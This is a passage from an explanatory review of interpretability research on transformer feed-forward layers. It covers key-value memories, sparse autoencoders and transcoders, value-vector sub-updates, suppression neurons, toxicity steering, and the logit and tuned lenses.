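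This limits what the 3.5 percent can explain. Even a cell with a readable key and a matching value supplies only one of the several hundred vectors that are added together, and the sum's top token is usually not the top token of any of them.

### How layers combine into a prediction

Geva and colleagues used the same 4,000 prefixes to compute averages over a sample that nobody had picked by hand, which *interpreting GPT* lacked. At each layer, they decoded the residual stream just before the feed-forward output is added to it and compared the top token with the model's final prediction. The two already matched for roughly a third of the prefixes in the bottom few layers. That share rose rapidly from layer 10, as did the probability of the final prediction.

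Geva and colleagues describe the early matches as predictions that the bottom layers have determined, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. It compares each layer with the final prediction separately, so a token that leads at layer 3 could lose the lead at layer 6 and regain it later. The figures also do not distinguish easy continuations, which a model could guess from the previous word, from ones that need more context.

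Almost none of the lower layers' values decode to a suitable word, but some of the information in those layers must already be in directions that the unembedding matrix can decode. Otherwise, the states in the lower half of the model would be unlikely to decode to the final token a third of the time, as they do.

To see what a feed-forward layer adds, Geva and colleagues compared the top token before the layer's update, the top token of the update alone and the top token after the update was added. In the vast majority of cases, adding the update left the top token unchanged, although the update's own top token was usually different. When the top token did change, it rarely became the update's top token. Usually it became a third token, an outcome they call a compromise.

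They conjecture that a layer can act as a veto, lowering the score of the top token so that another strong candidate overtakes it. That is possible, but the toy example shows that a compromise can arise without the layer having this function. If the state is (1, −0.2) and the update is (−0.2, 1), "dog" scores highest in the state, "cat" in the update, and "the" in their sum. Adding two lists of scores favours tokens that score fairly well in both, whatever the layers' function.

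Geva and colleagues also examined by hand 100 cases in which the last layer produced a compromise. In 34, the new word was related to the old one, as when "later" became "earlier" or "gastric" became "stomach". In the other 66, it was semantically distant, as when "people" became "same". Their term for the whole process, "refinement", fits the first group better than the second.

None of these experiments changed a cell and observed the effect on the output, and the token-removal test altered only the input text. They therefore cannot show whether the model's predictions depend on the patterns the cells match and the tokens they favour.

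### Cells compared with learned features

Later researchers doubted that single cells are the right units to study, because many cells respond to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of learned vectors, called features, using only a few at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

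In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra network is worth having by scoring the original cells on a benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders. In the explanation test, a language model summarises the texts that activate a unit, then uses the summary to predict where the unit is active in new text. In the probing test, simple classifiers use the activations to detect properties such as sentiment. The table gives average scores for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

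| Test and model | All cells | Ten strongest cells only | Sparse autoencoder | Cells with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, Gemma | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Explanation, Llama | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Probing, Gemma | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Probing, Llama | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The autoencoders are at most slightly better than the original cells. They did better at separating correlated properties such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found the score used to measure this unstable. The original cells were less likely to split a simple concept across several units.

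In the last column, an untrained network scores only 0.03 below the trained cells on both Gemma tests, so much of the benchmark score does not depend on anything the model has learned. Nearly equal scores on this benchmark therefore support the memory account only modestly.

The manual check was less encouraging. One author looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each unit, without knowing whether it was a feed-forward cell, a sparse autoencoder feature or a transcoder feature. Of the 50 cells from Gemma, six followed a superficial pattern, eight followed a conceptual one, and 36 had no clear pattern. Sparse autoencoder features did about the same, with 35 of 50 unclear, and transcoder features did somewhat better, with 23 unclear.

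Ye and colleagues judged 36 of 50 cells unclear, which is hard to reconcile with Geva and colleagues finding a pattern for every one of 160 keys. The studies used different models, texts and standards. Geva and colleagues needed only three similar prefixes out of 25, while Ye and colleagues asked whether the unit as a whole had a clear pattern. Both studies used one annotator per unit, so neither gives a firm estimate of how many cells a person can interpret.

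Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the missing intervention. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much it preferred the correct verb form, "have", to "has". They ranked the cells by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 cells preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting only those cells to their averages removed nearly all of it.

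Sets of sparse autoencoder features performed about equally well at the same size. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of the feed-forward output vector as units instead of the cells' coefficients, they needed about a hundred times as many. This is good evidence that the cells are meaningful units of computation. At least for subject-verb agreement, a small share of the cells accounts for the effect, even though hundreds are active at each position.

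*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that learned features partly reproduce the cells. It examined 13 open transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single cell. Such features are usually a small part of the learned set, but in late layers they are active so much more often than the rest that they account for around half of all feature activations or more. They are rare in early layers. When the same transcoder was trained twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times matched a single cell in this way.

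This helps explain why Ye and colleagues found that only 3 percent of one transcoder's features closely matched a cell, while 66 percent resembled none. They counted every feature equally and used a stricter threshold, so a few very active matches would barely affect their total.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether looking only at the strongest examples makes cells seem easier to interpret. At their highest activations, single cells were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they became noticeably harder to interpret when the examples came from the whole range of activations. The 2020 study looked at the top 25 prefixes for each key, which probably made the keys seem easier to interpret than they were.

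Some concepts have no dedicated cell. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three cells that each respond to several things, and none specific to the colour. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports more generally that groups of cells combine to represent a concept, and that one cell can belong to many groups. This fits the 2020 finding that a layer's output rarely comes from a single cell, but it means that reading the cells one at a time will miss part of what the layer represents.

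Most of these newer models also depart from the formula FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V. Their feed-forward layers are gated: each cell has two input vectors, and its coefficient is the product of two matches, one of them passed through a nonlinear function. Unlike a ReLU coefficient, this product can be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that at high activations such a cell behaves like two cells with different keys and opposite values. The layer can still be described as a lookup, but the same value vector can now raise the scores of a set of tokens on one input and lower them on another.

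### Whether "memory" is the right word

Geva and colleagues used "memory" to mean a store of text patterns and the words likely to follow them. Others soon extended the term to facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that two to five cells hold a fact such as the capital of Canada, and Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that extending the term to facts is an oversimplification.

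They first showed that the method for finding fact cells finds grammar cells just as easily. In BERT, one cell was linked to the singular words "this" and "that", and another to the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural cell to zero lowered the probability of plural words such as "several" and "various". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. The cell seems to track which words tend to appear together, which only partly matches the grammatical rule.

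Suppressing the cells reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between the correct and incorrect forms. The information was concentrated in those cells, but the rest of the network could usually reach the same answer without them.

ROME changes the output much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits do not carry over to reversed or reworded prompts as a change in knowledge should. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

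These results count against the claim about facts much more than against the 2020 claim. A key that matches "text ending in 'substitutes'" is a pattern of tokens, and Niu and colleagues accept that the cells store patterns which people can interpret. Even a literal lookup table should fail their tests. An edit that changes what the model retrieves for "The capital of Canada is" has no reason to change what it retrieves for "Rome is the capital of", because the two prompts match different keys. The failed edits suggest that the layers store something closer to a set of separate associations than to a fact that the model can use from any direction.

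The wider usage has persisted. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still lists the encoding of knowledge in feed-forward layers as a hypothesis. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) cites a competing description by Kobayashi and colleagues, in which these layers, together with layer normalisation, help adapt each word's representation to its context.

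Another objection is that "memory" suggests a passive store. Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, multiplied the feed-forward output of one layer at a time by factors from 0 to 2 while four models retrieved answers from long texts. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, removing the last layer's feed-forward output increased the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring alternative, and doubling it reduced the lead. If the layers only supplied stored information, weakening one should mostly make retrieval worse. About 60 percent of layers also changed their role between questions that repeated the wording of the answer passage and questions that shared few words with it.

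This does not rule out the key-value account, because a lookup can also do harm, for example when it retrieves a common continuation that competes with the answer in the text. It does show that whether a layer's stored associations help depends on what the residual stream already contains and what the task requires. This matters in practice because some designers now treat the memory as a separate part. *MemoryLLM* (2026) describes an architecture that, in Yang's summary, detaches feed-forward memory from attention and from the residual stream. Yang recommends testing whether such replacements push the hidden state in the right direction as well as whether they retrieve the right content.

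## Splitting feed-forward updates into single vectors

A cell's value vector rarely predicts the exact word that follows the text its key matches. It may still push the prediction in a recognisable direction, such as towards words for food, and many such pushes could combine to predict the next token. Geva and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by splitting each feed-forward output into sub-updates, each of which is one value vector multiplied by its memory coefficient. A layer with 4,096 cells therefore adds 4,096 sub-updates to the residual stream, many of them zero or close to it.

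### How one vector changes a token's odds

Let x be the hidden state just before the model adds the layer's output, and let e(w) be the output vector of token w. Without a final normalisation, softmax gives w the probability exp(e(w) · x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Adding one sub-update, m v, changes the probability to

p(w) = exp(e(w) · (x + m v)) / Z′ = exp(e(w) · x) × exp(e(w) · m v) / Z′

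The second step works because the dot product distributes over x + m v, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The sub-update therefore multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(e(w) · m v). The new total Z′ differs from Z, but it is the same for every token, so it drops out of a comparison between two tokens. The odds of token a over token b change by a factor of

exp(m (e(a) − e(b)) · v)

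The exponent e(w) · m v is the product of the coefficient m and e(w) · v, which Geva and colleagues call the static score. The static score depends only on the model's weights, so anyone can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model. The coefficient depends on the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. A positive m changes only the strength of the push. GPT-2's nonlinear function, GeLU, dips to about −0.17, so m can also be negative, which weakly reverses the push. Geva and colleagues found some of these reversed sub-updates among the ten largest in a layer.

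The toy layer of the previous section has two cells, with coefficients of 1 and 2 for the input (1, 0).

| Sub-update | Static scores: dog, cat, the | Scores times coefficient | Multipliers: dog, cat, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 2.72, 0.61, 1.65 |
| Cell 2 | 0, −0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.61, 0.61 |
| Both | | 1, −1, 0 | 2.72, 0.37, 1 |

Cell 1 raises the logits of both "dog" and "the", but raises that of "dog" more, which multiplies the odds of "dog" over "the" by 1.65. Cell 2 lowers the logit of "the" without changing that of "dog", which multiplies the odds by the same factor. Together they multiply the odds by 2.72, so the two tokens go from equally likely to probabilities of 0.71 for "dog" and 0.26 for "the".

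Cell 2 gives "dog" a score of zero, but if it acted alone, it would raise the probability of "dog" from 0.42 to 0.55 because it gives the other two tokens negative scores. A token's own score is therefore not enough to determine whether an update raised its probability.

Geva and colleagues tested whether leaving out the final normalisation matters by comparing the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each value vector with and without it. The overlap averaged 64.5 percent of the combined list, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. Most of the top tokens therefore stay the same, but this check does not measure how much the logits change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this for attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. They compared the usual estimate of a head's contribution to the correct token's logit, which holds the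 normalisation scale fixed, with the actual change in that logit after subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49 percent of the average true effect, but it fell to zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. They did not measure single cells, but their result is a reason not to take the multipliers literally in a normalised model.

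### What people see in the value vectors

Geva and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of two models, for a total of 160 from the 16-layer WikiText model of the 2020 study and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students read the 30 tokens with the highest static scores for each vector and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Those for one WikiText vector included adverbs such as "largely", "rapidly" and "effectively". As a control, which the 2020 study of keys lacked, the students also read token lists for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern.

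| Vectors | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole-layer outputs, ignoring common words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The totals understate the difference between real and random vectors. In the WikiText model, the only patterns in the random vectors were names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9 percent of the value vectors' top tokens fitted a pattern of meaning, compared with 4 percent of the random vectors' top tokens.

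These percentages depend on judgments that are hard to make. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average, and Geva and colleagues think the students missed many patterns. In the one full annotation they print, the annotator marked 24 of the 30 tokens as positions or directions, including "front", "aft" and "upstream". The annotator did not mark "hind", which was supplied with a dictionary definition describing a spotted fish. The annotator also counted "naming" as a pattern based on three tokens, although the instructions required four.

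At least 40 percent of tokens fitted a pattern in every layer of the WikiText model, including layers 1 to 10, where Geva and colleagues had found that a value's top token almost never matched the next word. A vector in a lower layer can evidently favour a recognisable group of words without predicting the next one. The lower layers are therefore less likely to be writing in directions unrelated to the output vectors, which would produce token lists like those of random vectors.

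Whether whole-layer outputs are less readable than their parts depends on whether one counts common words and punctuation. GPT-2's layer outputs fitted patterns more often than its value vectors did when these were included, but in both models the outputs fitted patterns less often than random vectors did when they were excluded. Common words reveal little about a topic, which is a reason to exclude them. However, they are very often the correct next token, so a layer output that favours "the" may be a good prediction even though it expresses no concept.

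Even a readable list of tokens may show only part of what a vector encodes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces a method for finding several concepts in the same vector. It searches for a direction close to the original vector that gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. It then hides those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions vocabulary channels.

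To test the channels, they removed one at a time from a cell's output vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They inserted the altered vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat its input, so that the model would put the vector's content into words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different channel from the same vector raised that frequency by 14 to 24 percent on average. The concepts in one vector therefore seem to be largely separable. But the test decodes the vector in isolation, so it does not measure how much each concept affects predictions on ordinary text.

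Avrahamy and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 7B, an open model, through its training. The cells' tendency to give extreme scores to a few tokens rose sharply early on and was strongest in the middle and final layers. Training therefore produces this structure, which the formula alone does not guarantee.

### When the final token takes the lead

To connect sub-updates with predictions, Geva and colleagues looked for what they call saturation events. A saturation event is an update after which the token the model finally predicts ranks first and stays first through the last layer.

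On 10,000 examples from WikiText, predictions tended to settle earlier in the WikiText model than in GPT-2. In the WikiText model, 26 percent had settled by layer 3, 35 percent by the middle of the network and 85 percent before the last layer. In the 24-layer GPT-2, only 12 percent had settled by the middle. The last three layers settled 58 percent, and the last layer alone settled a third of all predictions.

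The 2020 study found that the token the WikiText model finally predicted already ranked first in the bottom few layers for about a third of prefixes, but it didn't show whether that token stayed first. The new figures suggest that it usually did. They also show that the depth at which a prediction settles varies greatly between models. GPT-2 settles late, which fits the idea of gradual prediction less well. Its final token can still climb the ranking over many layers before reaching first place, but in a third of the GPT-2 examples another token ranked first until the end.

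### Promotion or veto

A token can rise to the top because an update raises its score or because the update lowers the scores of the tokens ahead of it. Geva and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that feed-forward layers work mainly by lowering the leading token's score. In 2022 they tested this on 2,000 texts with the WikiText model and the 24-layer GPT-2. For each layer, they took the ten largest sub-updates, measured by the absolute value of the coefficient times the length of the value vector.

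They then compared saturation events, excluding those in the last layer, with elimination events, which are the updates at which the leading token drops furthest down the ranking. For saturation events, they recorded the scores that the ten sub-updates gave to the new leader, and for elimination events, the scores given to the old leader. The table gives the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores, averaged over all events.

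| Model and event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiText model, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiText model, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

For ten randomly chosen sub-updates, the average highest and lowest token scores were within 0.2 of zero. The largest sub-updates change the token scores more than most sub-updates do.

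Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. When one token replaces another as the top candidate, a few sub-updates strongly raise the new leader's score. Sub-updates raise and lower the old leader's score by roughly equal amounts, so it seems to lose the lead mostly because other tokens rise past it. This is evidence against the idea that the layers usually change the prediction by vetoing the leading token.

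The evidence is much better for GPT-2 than for the WikiText model. In GPT-2, a mean of 1.3 over ten sub-updates adds up to 13 before normalisation. In the WikiText model, the mean is below 0.01, so the ten together add less than 0.1 to the winning token's score. That multiplies its unnormalised probability by at most 1.1. Some sub-updates push the token up, but others cancel nearly all of the effect. The token's rise in these events must therefore come mostly from the thousands of smaller sub-updates or from a fall in competing tokens' scores.

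Looking only at the token's own score also favours the promotion account. If "dog" in the toy layer were a saturation event, its scores would be 1 and 0, and the event would look like pure promotion because neither score is negative. But half of its logit gain over "the" comes from cell 2 lowering "the". Scores for the closest rival at each event would have helped to separate the two mechanisms.

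Another limit is that the ten sub-updates usually account for only about 5 percent of the summed lengths of all the sub-updates in a layer, though their share exceeds 10 percent in some layers. That is far more than their 0.24 percent share of the cells, but it leaves most of the update unexamined.

### Suppression in the last layers

Even in the 2022 data, some of the largest sub-updates in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of the WikiText model gave the leading token strongly negative scores rather than promoting it. Geva and colleagues grouped the value vectors by direction and traced the extreme scores to fewer than 2 percent of the vectors. Some of these are in the upper layers and favour rare tokens, while others are spread over all layers and favour very common ones. They are active mostly when the text is no more than three tokens long or the next token is obvious, such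 as a full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors favouring rare tokens pass along a finished prediction without changing its top tokens.

Later studies found that late layers regularly lower token scores as well as raise them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classified the neurons of five medium-sized GPT-2 models, trained from different random starting points, by how each neuron's effects on scores are distributed across tokens. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small group of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. For example, one prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a group. Adding a constant to every token's score does not change the shape of the distribution, so the classification avoids the problem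 that "dog" illustrates.

Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, until a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five models and in five Pythia models. The paper therefore amends Geva and colleagues' conclusion to add that late feed-forward layers build predictions by suppressing concepts as well as promoting them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extends the count to Microsoft's Phi models and describes the last stage as having more suppression neurons than prediction neurons.

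Suppression neurons that make years less likely are active far more often when the next token really is a year, so a suppression neuron does not necessarily remove a wrong answer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* interprets this as a kind of averaging, in which several imperfect neurons make a year more or less likely and their combined prediction is better calibrated. A veto of the leading token would look the same in the weights, so the two can only be told apart by how the neurons behave on text.

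Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared each neuron's input weights, which determine what it detects, with its output weights, which determine what it writes. Enrichment neurons add more of the direction they respond to, and depletion neurons reduce it. Across 12 models, enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. This comparison does not require decoding into tokens, so it provides separate evidence for the shift from adding to removing.

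The shift also appears in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in most of these models, prediction and suppression neurons tend to lie in the final layers, which run only once. In Ouro, they also lie in the repeated block, so the first layers of the next pass have to turn a state that already resembles a token prediction back into a form they can process.

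*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint about the last feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2, offers an explanation for the change with depth. In the middle layers, the right token does not yet rank highly, so raising its rank helps most. By the last layer, the list of candidates is nearly complete and only needs correcting.

Balogh studied the roughly 11 percent of tokens that strongly activate one particular cell, and grouped 20 cells, including that one, by how often they are active on those tokens. Ten of the cells lower the scores of wrong candidates, and setting them to zero raised perplexity by 1.3 percent. Setting another five to zero raised it by only 0.2 percent, although those five produce 54 percent of the length of the layer's output on these tokens. These effects are small and come from one layer of one model, but they show that the longest sub-updates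 need not be the most important. A method that studies only the ten longest could therefore miss important ones.

### Cells that change confidence without favouring any token

Some cells affect the prediction in ways that static scores don't show. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a cell in the last layer with unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. By the formula, its multipliers are all close to 1, so it should barely change the prediction. But forcing its activation higher made the final normalisation divide by a larger number, which shrank all the logits together. The prediction became less confident, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed.

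Suppose the toy model's hidden state had a third entry that no output vector uses, and the model divided the final state by its root mean square. The final state (2, −1, 0) would give "dog" a probability of 0.64. Adding the vector (0, 0, 3) would leave every unnormalised score unchanged but raise the divisor from 1.29 to 2.16. The probability of "dog" would fall to 0.53, but the tokens would stay in the same order.

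Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation on three such cells in GPT-2 medium. Holding any one of them at its average activation increased the original model's loss but made no difference in the version without normalisation. These cells affect the prediction through the scale of the hidden state, which a list of favoured tokens doesn't show.

### Two uses as tests of the account

Geva and colleagues changed some coefficients directly to reduce toxic language. In less than five minutes, they chose ten value vectors from the 24-layer GPT-2 by searching the token lists for words such as "safe" and "peace". One vector promotes "peaceful", "stable", "healthy" and "calm", and another promotes "thank" in many spellings. They fixed all ten coefficients at 3, a high value, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text.

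The share of completions that Perspective, an automatic service, graded as toxic fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. Lowering the probability of words that a deliberately toxic prompt would encourage reduced the toxic share to 37.2 percent, with a perplexity of 23.9. Blocking a list of words reduced it to 46.9 percent.

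Geva and colleagues also tried ten vectors drawn at random from those whose token lists Perspective had graded as harmless. These reduced toxicity only to 52.7 percent. They serve as a control because fixing any ten coefficients at 3 disturbs the model, which might by itself make its text less toxic. The hand-picked vectors did much better, so their token lists do help to predict their effect.

Unlike the annotation study, this experiment intervened on the model, and it shows that adding these vectors changes what the model writes. It does not show that GPT-2 normally relies on them to avoid toxic text. A cell's coefficient normally depends on how well the input matches its key, but the experiment held it at 3 whatever the text contained. Setting the same ten coefficients to zero and checking whether toxicity rose would have tested whether the model relies on these vectors.

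The second use was an early-exit rule, which stops the computation once the prediction seems settled. For each layer of the WikiText model, Geva and colleagues recorded which groups of similar value vectors supplied the ten largest sub-updates. They kept separate records for examples that saturated at that layer and examples that saturated later. On a new text, the model stops at a layer if the groups supplying its largest sub-updates there overlap more with the first record than with the second.

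The rule gave the same token as the full model 94.1 percent of the time and saved an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers, or 20 percent. Based on the saturation figures, a perfect rule would save about 6 layers, so this one achieves roughly half the possible saving. In GPT-2, where predictions settle later, even a perfect rule would save only about 18 percent.

The result shows that the largest sub-updates carry information about whether the prediction has settled. The hidden state also carries this information, since simple classifiers trained on it reached 94.4 percent accuracy and saved 18.8 percent of the layers. The rule uses the sub-updates without changing them, so its success does not show that they caused the prediction to settle. It is therefore weaker evidence than the toxicity experiment that sub-updates build the prediction.

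Both studies by Geva and colleagues leave attention out of the analysis, which the 2022 study lists as a limitation. In the "plasma" example from *interpreting GPT*, attention heads probably copied the word, and a full list of feed-forward sub-updates would miss their contribution. In the toxicity experiment, the ten vectors lie between layers 14 and 23, so later attention and feed-forward layers process the altered state before the model produces a token. Some of the drop in toxicity may come from how those layers respond to the change rather than from the scores that the vectors add directly.

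## Trained translations for models the logit lens cannot read

Static scores and the logit lens both multiply a vector from inside the network by the unembedding matrix, which assumes that the vector already uses the directions of the last hidden state. GPT-2 fits this assumption well enough for the results to look sensible, but Belrose and colleagues found several families of models that do not. They trained a small correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens, to find predictions that the logit lens misses. Unlike an untrained decoder, a trained one may produce a prediction that the model itself has not formed yet.

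### Failures of the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, on part of the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They used the extended logit lens from nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook, which runs the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it. Even this version produced no sensible predictions before layer 21.

The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half their layers, the top token is often the input token. nostalgebraist expected to see something similar in GPT-2's early layers but did not. The top token under the logit lens may therefore reflect the current token rather than a guess at the next one, depending on the model.

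The logit lens can also be biased, giving some tokens too much probability across a whole body of text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions, for both the intermediate and the final predictions. If a decoder is unbiased, the two averages agree even when it is wrong at every position, because its errors cancel out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This is very large, since even a small model gets the overall frequencies of tokens nearly right. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which has 75 times as many parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

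Belrose and colleagues argue that this bias rules out interpreting the intermediate predictions as a belief that each layer revises in light of new evidence. A rational agent cannot know the direction of its next revision in advance, because it would already have revised its belief. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain every evening and raises it to 30 percent every morning. If the morning forecasts are right on average, anyone who knows the pattern can profit in the long run by betting on rain at the evening odds. Someone who knows which tokens the logit lens undervalues at layer 10 can bet on those tokens in the same way.

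The argument is about the decoded predictions, which may differ from what the model has computed. A model could encode a well-calibrated prediction at layer 10 in directions that don't match the unembedding matrix, and the logit lens would still be biased. A lack of bias also doesn't show that there is a belief, since a decoder that always gave each token its average frequency would be unbiased without containing any information about the text.

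### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens in effect sets the outputs of all later layers to zero, which is an arbitrary choice. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the network may have come to rely on it as a constant.

In one variant of the toy model, the first layer moves the state to (−2.5, 3.5), which decodes to "cat", and the second adds (4.5, −4.5). If the second layer adds this vector whatever the input, a decoder that adds it too will reach the correct final state, (2, −1), and give "dog" its final probability of 0.71. Belrose and colleagues' first correction is therefore a learned constant vector b for each layer:

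LogitLens(h + b)

A constant cannot correct for a rotation. In nostalgebraist's imaginary network, a quarter turn takes the toy state (1, 0) to (0, 1), so that "cat" scores as high as "dog" should. Undoing the turn requires a different shift for each state, which a matrix can supply. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) takes (0, 1) back to (1, 0). Adding such a matrix, A, gives the full formula:

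TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer's translator consists of its own matrix A and constant b. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* documentation explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The matrix can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the constant can undo a shift.

Training adjusts only A and b and leaves the model's weights fixed. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the tuned lens prediction, averaged over many positions. Each translator starts with a matrix that leaves the state unchanged, so it begins close to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

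The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, not to predict the next word in the text. If the text continues with "billion" and the model gives "billion" a probability of 0.3, the tuned lens should also give it 0.3. A decoder trained on the actual words could learn facts about English that the model has not learned, so its accuracy would be weaker evidence about the model.

Keeping the model's unembedding matrix also limits what the decoder can learn. For the smallest GPT-2, the matrix A has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new matrix for each layer took considerably more steps than training A and often gave worse perplexity.

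### Outlier dimensions and drift

Hidden states differ between layers in two ways that could make the logit lens less accurate. The first is that a few entries vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. A very large entry causes the final normalisation to shrink the contribution of all the others to the logits. If an outlier is present in the middle layers but not at the end, or the reverse, the logit lens may give poor predictions even when the rest of the state is readable.

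The other difference, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, is more gradual. They compared layers by their covariance matrices, which record how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. With the two outliers removed, neighbouring layers of Pythia 12B had similar matrices, and the similarity fell steadily as the layers got further apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the last layer, whose directions the logit lens uses to read every layer.

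This partly supports nostalgebraist's idea that residual connections keep nearby layers in similar directions. It also shows how small changes between layers can add up, so a state many layers from the end may not be readable. But covariance is only indirect evidence, because two layers could vary in the same directions and still use them for different things.

A more direct test applied the translator trained for one layer to the states of another. The transfer penalty is how much the average negative log-probability of the true next token rises compared with using the same translator on its own layer. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was small for nearby layers and tended to be larger where the covariance matrices were less alike. The Spearman rank correlation between covariance similarity and transfer penalty was −0.78, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. Translators transferred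 worse from layers with the outliers to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, they gave a KL divergence from Vicuna's final output at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than translators trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left the directions that the tuned lens uses mostly intact.

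### Earlier and better predictions

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and in GPT-NeoX-20B. Its results also varied less than the logit lens's among the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in the decoder, so those predictions come from both the translator and that layer. For BLOOM, they tested the decoder with and without the last layer, and training helped in both cases.

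The tuned lens was also much less biased than the logit lens, but its training makes this likely. If a decoder had one adjustable constant for each token's logit, minimising the KL divergence would make its average probabilities match the model's exactly on the training text. The translator has fewer adjustable constants than there are tokens, so the match is only approximate. Low bias therefore shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence that the model updates anything like a belief.

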